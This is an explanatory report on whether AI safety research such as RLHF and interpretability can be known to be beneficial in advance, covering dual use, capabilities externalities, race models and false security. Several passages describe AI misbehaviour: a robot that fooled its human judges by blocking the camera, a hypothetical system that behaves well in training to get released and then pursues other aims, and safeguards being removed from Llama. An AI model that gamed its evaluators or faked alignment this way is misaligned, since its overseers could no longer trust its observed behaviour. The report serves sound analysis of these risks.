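# Can AI Research Be Shown in Advance to Be Beneficial?

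## What would it mean for AI research to be definitely beneficial?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Researchers study, among other things, how to make a system follow its user's intentions, how to read the computations inside it, and how to keep it reliable in situations that its developers did not foresee. Many of them chose the work because they want to help people, and they would like some assurance that it does. People disagree about whether anyone can have that assurance for a whole line of research before seeing what others do with the results.

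Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no area of AI research is definitely beneficial, including technical AI safety and technical AI alignment. Critch, a mathematician who has worked as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, says AI researchers have a strong drive to find an area that is "definitely helpful somehow", so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argues that whether an idea is safe depends on the people and institutions that receive it.

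In this report, a research direction is a line of technical work with a common aim, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), rather than a single paper. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning and writing code. Alignment is the degree to which a system acts as its developer or operator intends, and the principal is the person or organisation whose intentions it serves. A well-aligned system can therefore do great harm if its principal wants it to. A result is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends.

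Critch claims that every advance in safety or alignment has dual use, and he gives three examples. An obedient AI will help a user who is building an unsafe and more powerful AI, for instance by writing the code. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building and so build it faster, which may worsen a race between companies. A truthful AI will truthfully answer the questions of someone building an unsafe AI. He adds that companies almost immediately use any improvement in making AI do what people want, both in products and in their own programming tools, so safety research nearly always brings more powerful AI closer. Researchers call this effect a capabilities externality.

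Critch does not treat hastening powerful AI as harmful in itself, though. If computing hardware accumulates for years before someone finds a method that exploits it, the resulting AI could gain power very suddenly, and an earlier arrival might have been safer. So researchers cannot tell good work from bad by asking whether it speeds up powerful AI. Critch offers no other rule, but he asks researchers to think through who will use their results and for what.

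Other branches of engineering reached a similar premise long before. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that researchers in system safety, who have studied accidents in automated systems for decades, assume that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe on their own. The analysis must also cover the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system. For example, according to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. This supports a weaker claim than Critch's thesis, since seat belts still protect women, though less well than men.

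*AI safety is sometimes a model property* takes a middle position, arguing that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of its use. It responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had denied that safety belongs to the model at all. One can accept the paper's position and still agree with Critch, because where engineers should install a safeguard is a separate question from what determines its value once it is there.

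### Earlier attempts to choose the beneficial kind of research

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the wish to steer technology toward protection back to the Mohists of China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught defensive warfare to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he coined the term "differential technological development" for a strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argues that no ban on a technology with large commercial potential would be fully effective, because too many independent powers could pursue it. With something like a self-replicating nanorobot, one breach could be fatal. But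 people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. He counts developments that help attack and defence equally as broadly neutral for security.

Sorting technologies this way is harder than the definition suggests. In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth promoting, arguing that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help against other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that many people would classify it that way today, and wonders whether the label just depends on which danger people happen to be discussing. He also objects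 that superintelligence would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

A missile shield raises the same difficulty, because it protects a country but may also make that country more willing to strike first. Nielsen does accept some cases as clearly beneficial, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering. For new technologies with long-run effects, he wants independent people to assess them repeatedly. Bostrom reserved the phrase "beneficial in almost all scenarios" for developments outside technology, such as peace and international cooperation.

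AI researchers took up a related aim in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter noted that the field had worked mostly on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose, and called for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable. Its thousands of signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

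A companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, went further and defined "robust" as meaning that "the benefits are guaranteed". It then glossed the guarantee as AI systems doing "what we want them to do". Its technical programme for the near term has four branches:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave in unwanted ways;
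- security against manipulation by unauthorised parties;
- control, or the ability to correct a system once it is running.

A system could pass on all four counts and still serve an authorised principal with harmful aims. The survey does list questions about autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment, but it puts them under law, ethics and economics. The computer science it proposes could at best guarantee that a system does what "we" want, and Critch's objection is about who "we" turn out to be.

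### Four claims that "beneficial" can stand for

Someone who calls a research direction beneficial may be making any of four claims, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless in every use | Nobody could do harm with the results | A single harmful use |
| Robust benefit | Doing the research is better than not doing it in every plausible scenario | A plausible scenario in which doing it is no better, or worse |
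| Expected benefit | The research does more good than harm when outcomes are weighted by probability | A weighted total of zero or less |
| Differential benefit | The research improves safety more than it improves capabilities | An equal or larger gain in capabilities |

Vaccines, one of Bostrom's examples, show how the four differ. They are not harmless in every use. Nielsen points out that a government can deny a vaccine to a group it wishes to harm, and that a state might develop one as part of a biological weapons programme. He still judges vaccines to be clearly protective overall.

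Whether a vaccine has robust benefit depends on a comparison with the world in which nobody developed it. Suppose a government withholds doses from a minority. This is cruel, but the minority faces the same disease it would have faced without the vaccine, and everyone else is better protected, so this misuse alone does not refute robust benefit. The weapons programme might refute it. If a state releases a disease only because the vaccine has made its own soldiers immune, the vaccine has made the world worse, and anyone who finds that scenario plausible has to give up the claim.

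Research can have a positive expected benefit even if it does harm in some plausible scenarios. Let Δ(s) be the difference that the research makes in scenario s, and p(s) the probability of that scenario. Robust benefit requires Δ(s) > 0 in every plausible scenario, while expected benefit requires only that the sum of p(s) × Δ(s) over all scenarios be positive. To use invented figures, the vaccine might save 10,000 lives in an ordinary outbreak but lead to 100,000 deaths if it emboldens an attacker. With a 2% chance of attack, the expected result is 0.98 × 10,000 − 0.02 × 100,000, or 7,800 lives saved. The expected result becomes negative once the chance of attack exceeds one in eleven, about 9%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the vaccine but disagree about its expected benefit because they disagree about how likely one government is to attack.

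A claim of differential benefit involves another kind of comparison. For a vaccine, the counterpart of "capabilities" is the power to attack with disease, and the claim holds if the research strengthens defence more than attack. Bostrom's strategy relies on similar judgements, but he applied them to the order in which whole technologies arrive, while the claim here concerns a single research direction. Research could pass this test and still do harm on balance, so the claim is weaker than it may sound.

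Being harmless is also no proof of being useful. A theorem that nobody ever applies harms no one and helps no one.

### What Critch's argument refutes, and the replies to it

Each of Critch's three examples describes a possible harmful use, which is enough to refute "harmless in every use." The examples leave the other three claims open, just as a vaccine's military use does. One reader of the essay made the point by noting that no ball bearing is a perfect sphere and that it only has to be close enough to one.

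Critch also asserts that safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe. If he is right, at least some of them lack robust benefit. He bases the assertion on some fifteen years of following the debate and thousands of hours of conversation, and he offers no case in which anyone measured the harm. His judgement is informed, but it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs or how large it is.

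In the discussion that followed, he made a broader claim. Nobody, he wrote, can adequately check whether an area of purely technical AI research will help or hinder human flourishing without a social model, an account of how individuals, businesses and governments will use the resulting technology. This claim concerns what someone would have to know to say that a research direction has robust or expected benefit, and it leaves open whether the direction does. In the notation above, the point is hard to avoid because Δ(s) depends on what people do in scenario s. Critch and David Krueger had already attempted impact assessments of many research directions in a 2020 report.

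One critic objected that the conclusion depends on how one defines alignment. In a common narrow usage, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator wants something good. If such an AI then helps cause a disaster, the critic would say that alignment succeeded and something else went wrong. Critch can accept that description and keep his thesis, since the disaster happens whichever definition is used. But the narrow definition lets researchers treat alignment as a separate problem, and the critic also argued that this problem is worth solving.

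That argument weighs the danger that AI destroys the world because its makers could not specify safe goals against the danger that it does so because it obeys the wrong people. Someone who thinks the first danger is much more likely has good reason to work on obedience without tracing every application, and the critic held that such work could help in expectation even if it brought powerful AI sooner. He conceded that obedience is not "definitely helpful" but called it very likely helpful. In the terms used above, he gave up robust benefit and defended expected benefit. His disagreement with Critch is then about the relative size of the two dangers, which neither of them estimated.

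Another reader asked what would have happened with less safety research. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems do as customers ask, so they would have funded cruder methods of doing this. The resulting systems might have been about as capable but less well aligned. If so, most of the acceleration that Critch describes would have occurred anyway, and he attributes too much of it to safety research. The reader admitted that they hadn't worked the argument out, and settling the matter would require evidence about what companies would have built.

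One proposal for making alignment independent of its setting was to align AI directly with human flourishing, so that it would not simply defer to whoever gives the instructions. Critch shared the goal and replied with his point about social models, while others noted that philosophers have never agreed on what flourishing is. Another reader said that for the proposal to work, the AI would have to learn human values by research, as a social scientist might, and those values would have to be objective facts, fixed largely by evolution and independent of culture. The process might then reach nearly the same result whoever started it. The reader called these assumptions strong and expected that an alignment technique would generally turn out differently in North Korea than in North America.

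The most concrete counterexamples were public demonstrations of danger. One reader cited tests for dangerous capabilities in new models, as well as BadLlama, in which researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's openly released Llama model. Such work alerts developers and officials to risks they might otherwise dismiss, and the reader thought it overwhelmingly positive. Another reader replied that these projects had all made their results public, which is not a technical feature of the research. If only an unscrupulous company had the same findings, they would mainly help it get around the safeguards. Publication is also risky, because full instructions for removing safeguards help anyone who wants to remove them, but researchers can announce that a method works without releasing the details.

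## How does safety research end up making AI more capable?

Critch argues that safety research nearly always brings more powerful AI closer. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, written for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) explain how this can happen. They start from the idea that progress on safeguards, such as alignment, licensing rules and better cybersecurity, should outpace progress on dangerous capabilities. An alignment project can therefore backfire if it advances capabilities more than safeguards, even if it achieves all its goals. They call this the relative progress problem and trace it to four causes.

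One way is that alignment makes AI systems more useful. A chatbot that does what its developer intends is usually a better product, and developers will release a system more widely once it is less risky. Better safety tools can also remove legal obstacles. For example, several jurisdictions have considered requiring AI decisions to be explainable in certain settings, and advances in interpretability would help developers comply. A more useful system earns more money, which pays for training the next one, and its success attracts rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red". Developers also use existing AI systems to improve the hardware, algorithms and data behind new ones, so a more useful system speeds up work on its successor.

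Safety research can also produce ideas for building stronger systems. Someone who studies the inside of a model to find out whether it is deceiving people may learn how to design a better model. Guest and colleagues doubt that this effect is large, because so many people are already looking for such ideas.

Safety grants can also end up paying for work that makes AI more capable, because researchers who want to build stronger systems may describe their work as risk reduction when they apply. Funders will struggle to catch this, because reasonable people disagree about what a project mainly advances, and safety and capabilities work need the same hardware and expertise. Large programmes with vague aims are the most vulnerable to this, and the authors worry about loosely sketched proposals for a "CERN for AI safety".

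Finally, warnings about AI can make people want to build it, since an argument that AI could be catastrophic usually implies that it could be very powerful. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Guest and colleagues think further warnings may add little to this effect, because the power of AI already gets so much public attention. That may be right about warnings given in 2023, but it doesn't apply to earlier ones, which reached a much smaller audience that included the founders of these three companies.

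The authors did not measure any of these effects, and they expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if funders take precautions. For example, they suggest that researchers consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards, although they admit this would make the findings harder to check and build on.

### Learning from human feedback

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called a reward. A video game supplies its own score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well a system cleans a table or scrambles an egg. With a rough formula, the system may find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

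*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people instead. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that communicating our actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing concerns that these systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values. In the same introduction, they said that solving this problem could also extend the reach of machine learning. The researchers had a real safety motive, but they also saw from the start that their method could make AI more capable.

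Their training process has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward from a second neural network, the reward predictor.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward predictor adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices.

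The link between scores and choices is a simple formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal total predicted rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the probabilities for the clips fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

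People had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, which took between 30 minutes and five hours in the experiments with human judges. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they had no obvious formula. On some tasks, systems trained on human feedback did better than systems trained on the true score, possibly because the human judgements gave better guidance along the way.

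OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model it had trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Predicting text isn't the same as following instructions, and GPT-3 often made things up or ignored what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired 40 contractors to help correct this. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

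The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the model should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

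Whether this made the model more capable depends on what counts as capability. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already do things like summarise code or answer questions about it, but only with more careful prompting. When they gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%, so part of InstructGPT's advantage was that people found it easier to use. The training initially made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful without making it much better at the standard tests. If it sped up AI progress, it probably did so mainly by attracting money and attention.

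Both arrived with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. He says ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence.

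### Would companies have done it anyway?

Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, since people cannot reliably judge the actions of a system that understands the consequences better than they do. He wanted to study improvements such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with such training. He thought researchers had to build the basic version before they could learn how it failed.

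He gave several reasons for thinking the acceleration was small. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF on their own once it mattered to their profits. Safety researchers are also a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Slower progress now might also lead to faster progress later, because people who underestimate AI for longer will invest more abruptly when they realize what it can do. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

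A critic who replied to the essay thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only capabilities-focused company to have set up its own version in the meantime was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He estimated that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat window, which let the public see progress they had missed.

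Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic was measuring against total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16. Both estimates are guesses by well-informed people, and they differ by months at most.

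Two cases offer some evidence on whether imitation would have done as well. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model trained only on the contractors' example answers. People clearly preferred InstructGPT, choosing it about 73% of the time, but this doesn't show that the weaker model would have failed as a product. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine that turned aggressive with some users. The critic saw this as what happens when a company relies on the next-best method. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Neither knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

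Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF also weakens his case for having done it. If companies would have developed it a few years later, the early research brought both the safety benefits and the commercial ones forward by only those few years. He told the critic that the head start was valuable because researchers could move on to harder problems sooner. But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well with GPT-3, and that he had underestimated by a factor of about a hundred how large a model the debate method would need. The head start was therefore less useful than he had hoped.

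In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) admired the essay's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten superintelligence. Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so reliable triggers are part of what makes nuclear weapons a threat.

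The comparison is good but limited, because it assumes there was no other way to make the trigger. Christiano replies that there were several other ways and that companies had strong reasons to find them. Nielsen does not estimate how much sooner AI advanced because safety researchers made the trigger first, and without an estimate it is hard to say how much of the race to blame on them.

By 2025 Nielsen had a better argument, which starts from the same fact that Christiano relied on. Companies pay for alignment because customers want it, so Nielsen calls it "market-supplied safety". The market does not pay for other kinds of safety, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that a superintelligence might help people invent. Someone who joins a company's alignment team therefore adds to the kind of safety that would have existed anyway. Guest and colleagues similarly advise public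 funders to concentrate on work that reduces large-scale risks more than it increases usefulness, because otherwise the funders may just be paying for what companies would have done themselves.

Nielsen goes further, saying he believes that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. This claim is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If the market would have supplied the same work without these employees, their joining did little good or harm.

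### The dispute over interpretability

RLHF makes a model a better product. Interpretability's effect on capabilities is harder to judge, because a researcher can study a model without changing it, and people have drawn opposite conclusions.

In one exchange among safety researchers, an optimist said that the field had done almost nothing to make AI more capable, and challenged the others to name one substantial advance in AI performance that had depended on it. His opponent drew on other branches of computing, such as computer graphics, where programmers rely on detailed tools that show what each stage of a program is doing and would progress much more slowly without them. AI developers mostly lack such tools and work by trial and error, so he expected good interpretability tools to speed them up dramatically.

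Someone else then gave the example of Hyena, a 2023 model design. Its designers wanted models to take more text into account at once. They drew on interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. Guest and colleagues cite the same case and report that the designers said their work "would not have been possible" without this inspiration.

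Hyena shows that interpretability research can contribute to capabilities, but it only partly meets the optimist's challenge. He had asked for a substantial advance that depended on interpretability, and even the person who offered the example said only that Hyena might allow much longer texts if it delivered what its designers promised.

The optimist's point that interpretability had done little for capabilities up to 2023 is also only partly reassuring. Its tools may not yet have been good enough to help anyone much, including safety researchers. Another participant observed that the field aims to help people steer AI systems and make them more reliable. If a tool helps a safety researcher find out why a model gives false answers, a product team will use it to improve the model it sells. The externality should therefore grow as the research succeeds. How much it grows is an empirical question,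 which the optimist proposed settling by measuring safety and general capabilities separately.

### The negative alignment tax

Researchers also use "alignment tax" more broadly, for any disadvantage of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. People had usually assumed that the best possible tax was zero. In 2024 a group of alignment researchers argued for pursuing methods with a negative alignment tax, which make a system both safer and better at its work.

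The group argued that companies have enormous financial reasons to build more capable AI, and doubted that anything would stop them. If a safety method reduces performance, its use depends on every developer's goodwill. They expected methods that improve performance to spread, because developers who left them out would fall behind. They offered RLHF as an early and imperfect example, since the leading companies had adopted it largely to stay competitive. They also pointed to o1, a model OpenAI released that year, which did about four times better on a difficult test of resistance to harmful requests. They attributed the improvement to a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. One reader noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using that method.

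Some objected that the examples combined two kinds of training. Developers train a chatbot to answer questions well, which makes it more useful, and to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it less useful to some users. A model trained only to be helpful might be more capable still. On this view, training the model to refuse makes it less capable, but the gain from the rest of the training hides the loss.

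Others objected to the improvement in performance itself. They argued that RLHF makes AI more valuable, so companies build more of it, which is what safety researchers were worried about in the first place. The group replied that companies were pushing ahead at full speed with or without methods that made their systems safer. This is the same argument Christiano made, and it is stronger if the acceleration was days rather than months.

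But even if the acceleration is small, the case for a negative tax is incomplete. Another reader pointed out that a method can improve performance without making safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI. One critic gave the example of spam. A company can use RLHF to train a system to find and remove spam accounts, with people rating its decisions. A spammer can use it to train a system to write convincing spam, with people rating how human the messages sound and how much they want to buy the product. The critic thought the spammer had the easier job. The group agreed that better performance alone was not enough, and said they were looking for methods whose capability gains come from the safety property itself, so that a developer could not have one without the other. RLHF is not such a method, because the spammer gets the same performance gain as the company.

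## Can safer AI lead developers to take more risk?

Safety research can also do harm without making any AI system more capable. If it makes a dangerous system just safe enough for a company to release, but not safe enough for society to benefit, the public faces a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

For example, suppose a developer earns 10 by releasing a system and nobody else benefits. An accident would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50 in lawsuits and lost sales. If p is the probability of an accident, the developer's expected profit is 10 − 50p, so it releases the system when p is below 20%. The expected gain to society as a whole is 10 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 1%.

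| Accident risk | Developer's expected profit from release | Does the developer release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 19% | +0.5 | Yes | −180 |
| 10% | +5 | Yes | −90 |
| 0.5% | +9.75 | Yes | +5 |

Research that cuts a system's risk from 30% to 10% makes it three times safer but leaves society 90 worse off, because the developer now releases it. If the research cuts the risk to 0.5% instead, society gains 5. The research can do harm only if it brings the risk below 20%, the threshold at which the developer releases the system. A developer whose system started at 19% would have released it anyway, so cutting that risk to 10% halves society's expected loss.

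Researchers rarely know in advance how much a method will reduce the risk. Suppose a project starts at 30% risk and will end at either 0.5% or 10%. Its expected benefit is positive only if the chance of the better result is above 90/95, or about 95%.

That standard is demanding, but it depends on the assumption that the developer gets all of the benefit and bears only 5% of the harm. If customers also gain 100 from the release, society gains whenever the risk is below 11%, and cutting the risk from 30% to 10% brings an expected gain of 10. The valley exists only if the developer's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Guest and colleagues think AI developers may well be in this position, though they did not try to measure it. This position is most plausible for catastrophes, since no company could bear more than a tiny share of the harm.

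The same problem can arise before release, because a capable enough model may be dangerous even during training or testing. It also applies to anyone else who influences the decision, such as a regulator who will approve a system once the risk seems tolerable.

### The false sense of security

So far the developer has known the true risk. If safety research makes a system look safer than it is, even a conscientious developer may release it. Suppose the developer in the example cares about the whole loss of 1,000 and believes that the risk is 0.5% when it is 10%. It expects society to gain 5, but at the true risk society's expected loss is 90.

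Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pick up objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the human judges as if it was holding the object. A more advanced system might deliberately behave well during training so that its developer would release it, and then pursue other aims. In 2023, they called this scenario hypothetical because models at the time did not seem capable of such sophisticated deception.

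Developers can also make this mistake when a safety method works but covers only some of the dangers. For example, a company might train a model not to help terrorists use viruses but fail to notice that it still gives advice about other pathogens. Or a method might work well on today's systems but fail on stronger ones. If people conclude from its success that AI in general is safe, they may not prepare for the stronger systems.

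Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use RLHF to make its Bing chatbot better behaved. The chatbot's outbursts made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. This argument is reasonable for one embarrassing chatbot, but it gets weaker as systems become more powerful and their failures more harmful. Greater awareness also helps only if somebody acts on it.

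### When partial safety is worse than none

One essay on when safety research does harm uses the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell such a robot, so its maker has to solve at least that problem before making money and building a stronger version. Whether solving it is good depends on how the stronger version might fail.

The essay's worst case is a world where safety is very hard to achieve, a system is either safe or catastrophic, and the people in charge don't realise this. A modest amount of extra research is then unlikely to find the full solution, but it may remove the visible failures that were keeping companies cautious. Developers see one well-behaved product after another and expect the next to be safe too. The danger might then appear suddenly, perhaps when a system gains a new skill such as recognising that it is in training.

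The outlook is much better if safety is achievable but uncertain, because extra research may then determine whether the first very powerful systems are safe. The essay also argues that if failures get worse gradually, any safety research reduces the damage. That is true if developers would release their systems anyway. But gradual failure does not remove the dangerous valley. In the worked example, the risk falls smoothly, and society still loses when it falls past 20%.

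The author also expected abstract research to make more difference than research on current models, because companies have less reason to do it. This can make abstract research more valuable or more harmful. For example, it could supply the one missing piece that makes a nearly safe system profitable, when perhaps nobody else would have supplied it.

The author concluded that safety research should continue while its value is uncertain, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A reader replied that stopping is often harder, because people come to earn their living from the programme.

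### Races between developers

A developer with rivals also has to consider that one of them may finish first if it waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

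A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity is 0 if the teams don't care who wins and 1 if they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its precautions until a better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. Suppose there are n teams, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so it also loses ε/n through the added risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

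With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their 50% chance to zero. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research in their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose research halves the amount that precautions slow a team down. This has the same effect as doubling µ, and the risk for the two hostile teams who don't know either team's capability falls from 50% to zero.

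The result is very different if research makes haste less dangerous. Suppose a team with safety s causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s), where k is less than 1. The same calculation gives a total risk of 1 − kµ/(en) as long as the teams take some precautions, so the risk rises as k falls. When k is 0.8, the teams cut their precautions so much that the risk rises from 50% to 60%. It peaks at 67% when k is two-thirds, the point at which they stop taking any precautions. Further research then reduces the risk, but the risk drops below the original 50% only when k is less than one-half.

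Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar pattern in a preliminary model of two states racing to deploy a new military technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe, which gives both states a reason to wait.

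In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time someone deploys it:

- above about 20%, neither state uses it until someone has fully mastered the technology;
- between about 17% and 20%, they use it if the state that is behind catches up;
- below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race.

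The overall chance of disaster therefore jumps whenever a safety improvement takes the technology below one of these thresholds. It is lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that both states avoid it.

The effect of better safety knowledge depends on the enmity between rivals. Bitter rivals are already willing to use the most dangerous version, so making it safer is more likely to help. Better safety knowledge is more likely to increase the risk between moderate rivals, because they were being careful and may become less so. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model.

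These results depend on both states knowing the risks and preferring defeat to disaster. Stafford and colleagues looked only at the safest of the possible outcomes, so real rivals might do worse. The sudden jumps occur because states can choose only among a few versions of the technology. But the underlying effect does not depend on this restriction, since teams in the modified version of Armstrong's model can adjust their safety by any amount and still end up in more danger. Stafford and colleagues got broadly similar results when they added more states, removed the completely safe level, or made a disaster harm mainly the state that caused it.

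They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to make a powerful weapon much safer, or else improve a weaker version so that states have a safer substitute. In the worked example, waiting would mean keeping the method private until the risk was below 1%. This would avoid the valley, but other researchers would find it harder to spot mistakes in the method.

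### What kind of safety progress encourages restraint?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest rate at which AI capabilities can advance. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge.

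The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety knowledge. Suppose their profits grow at a rate γ when both race, and racing brings a constant risk of disaster λ per year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow more slowly, at gγ, but they face no risk. If the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, they do better when both keep pace than when both race, provided λ is greater than (1 − g)γ.

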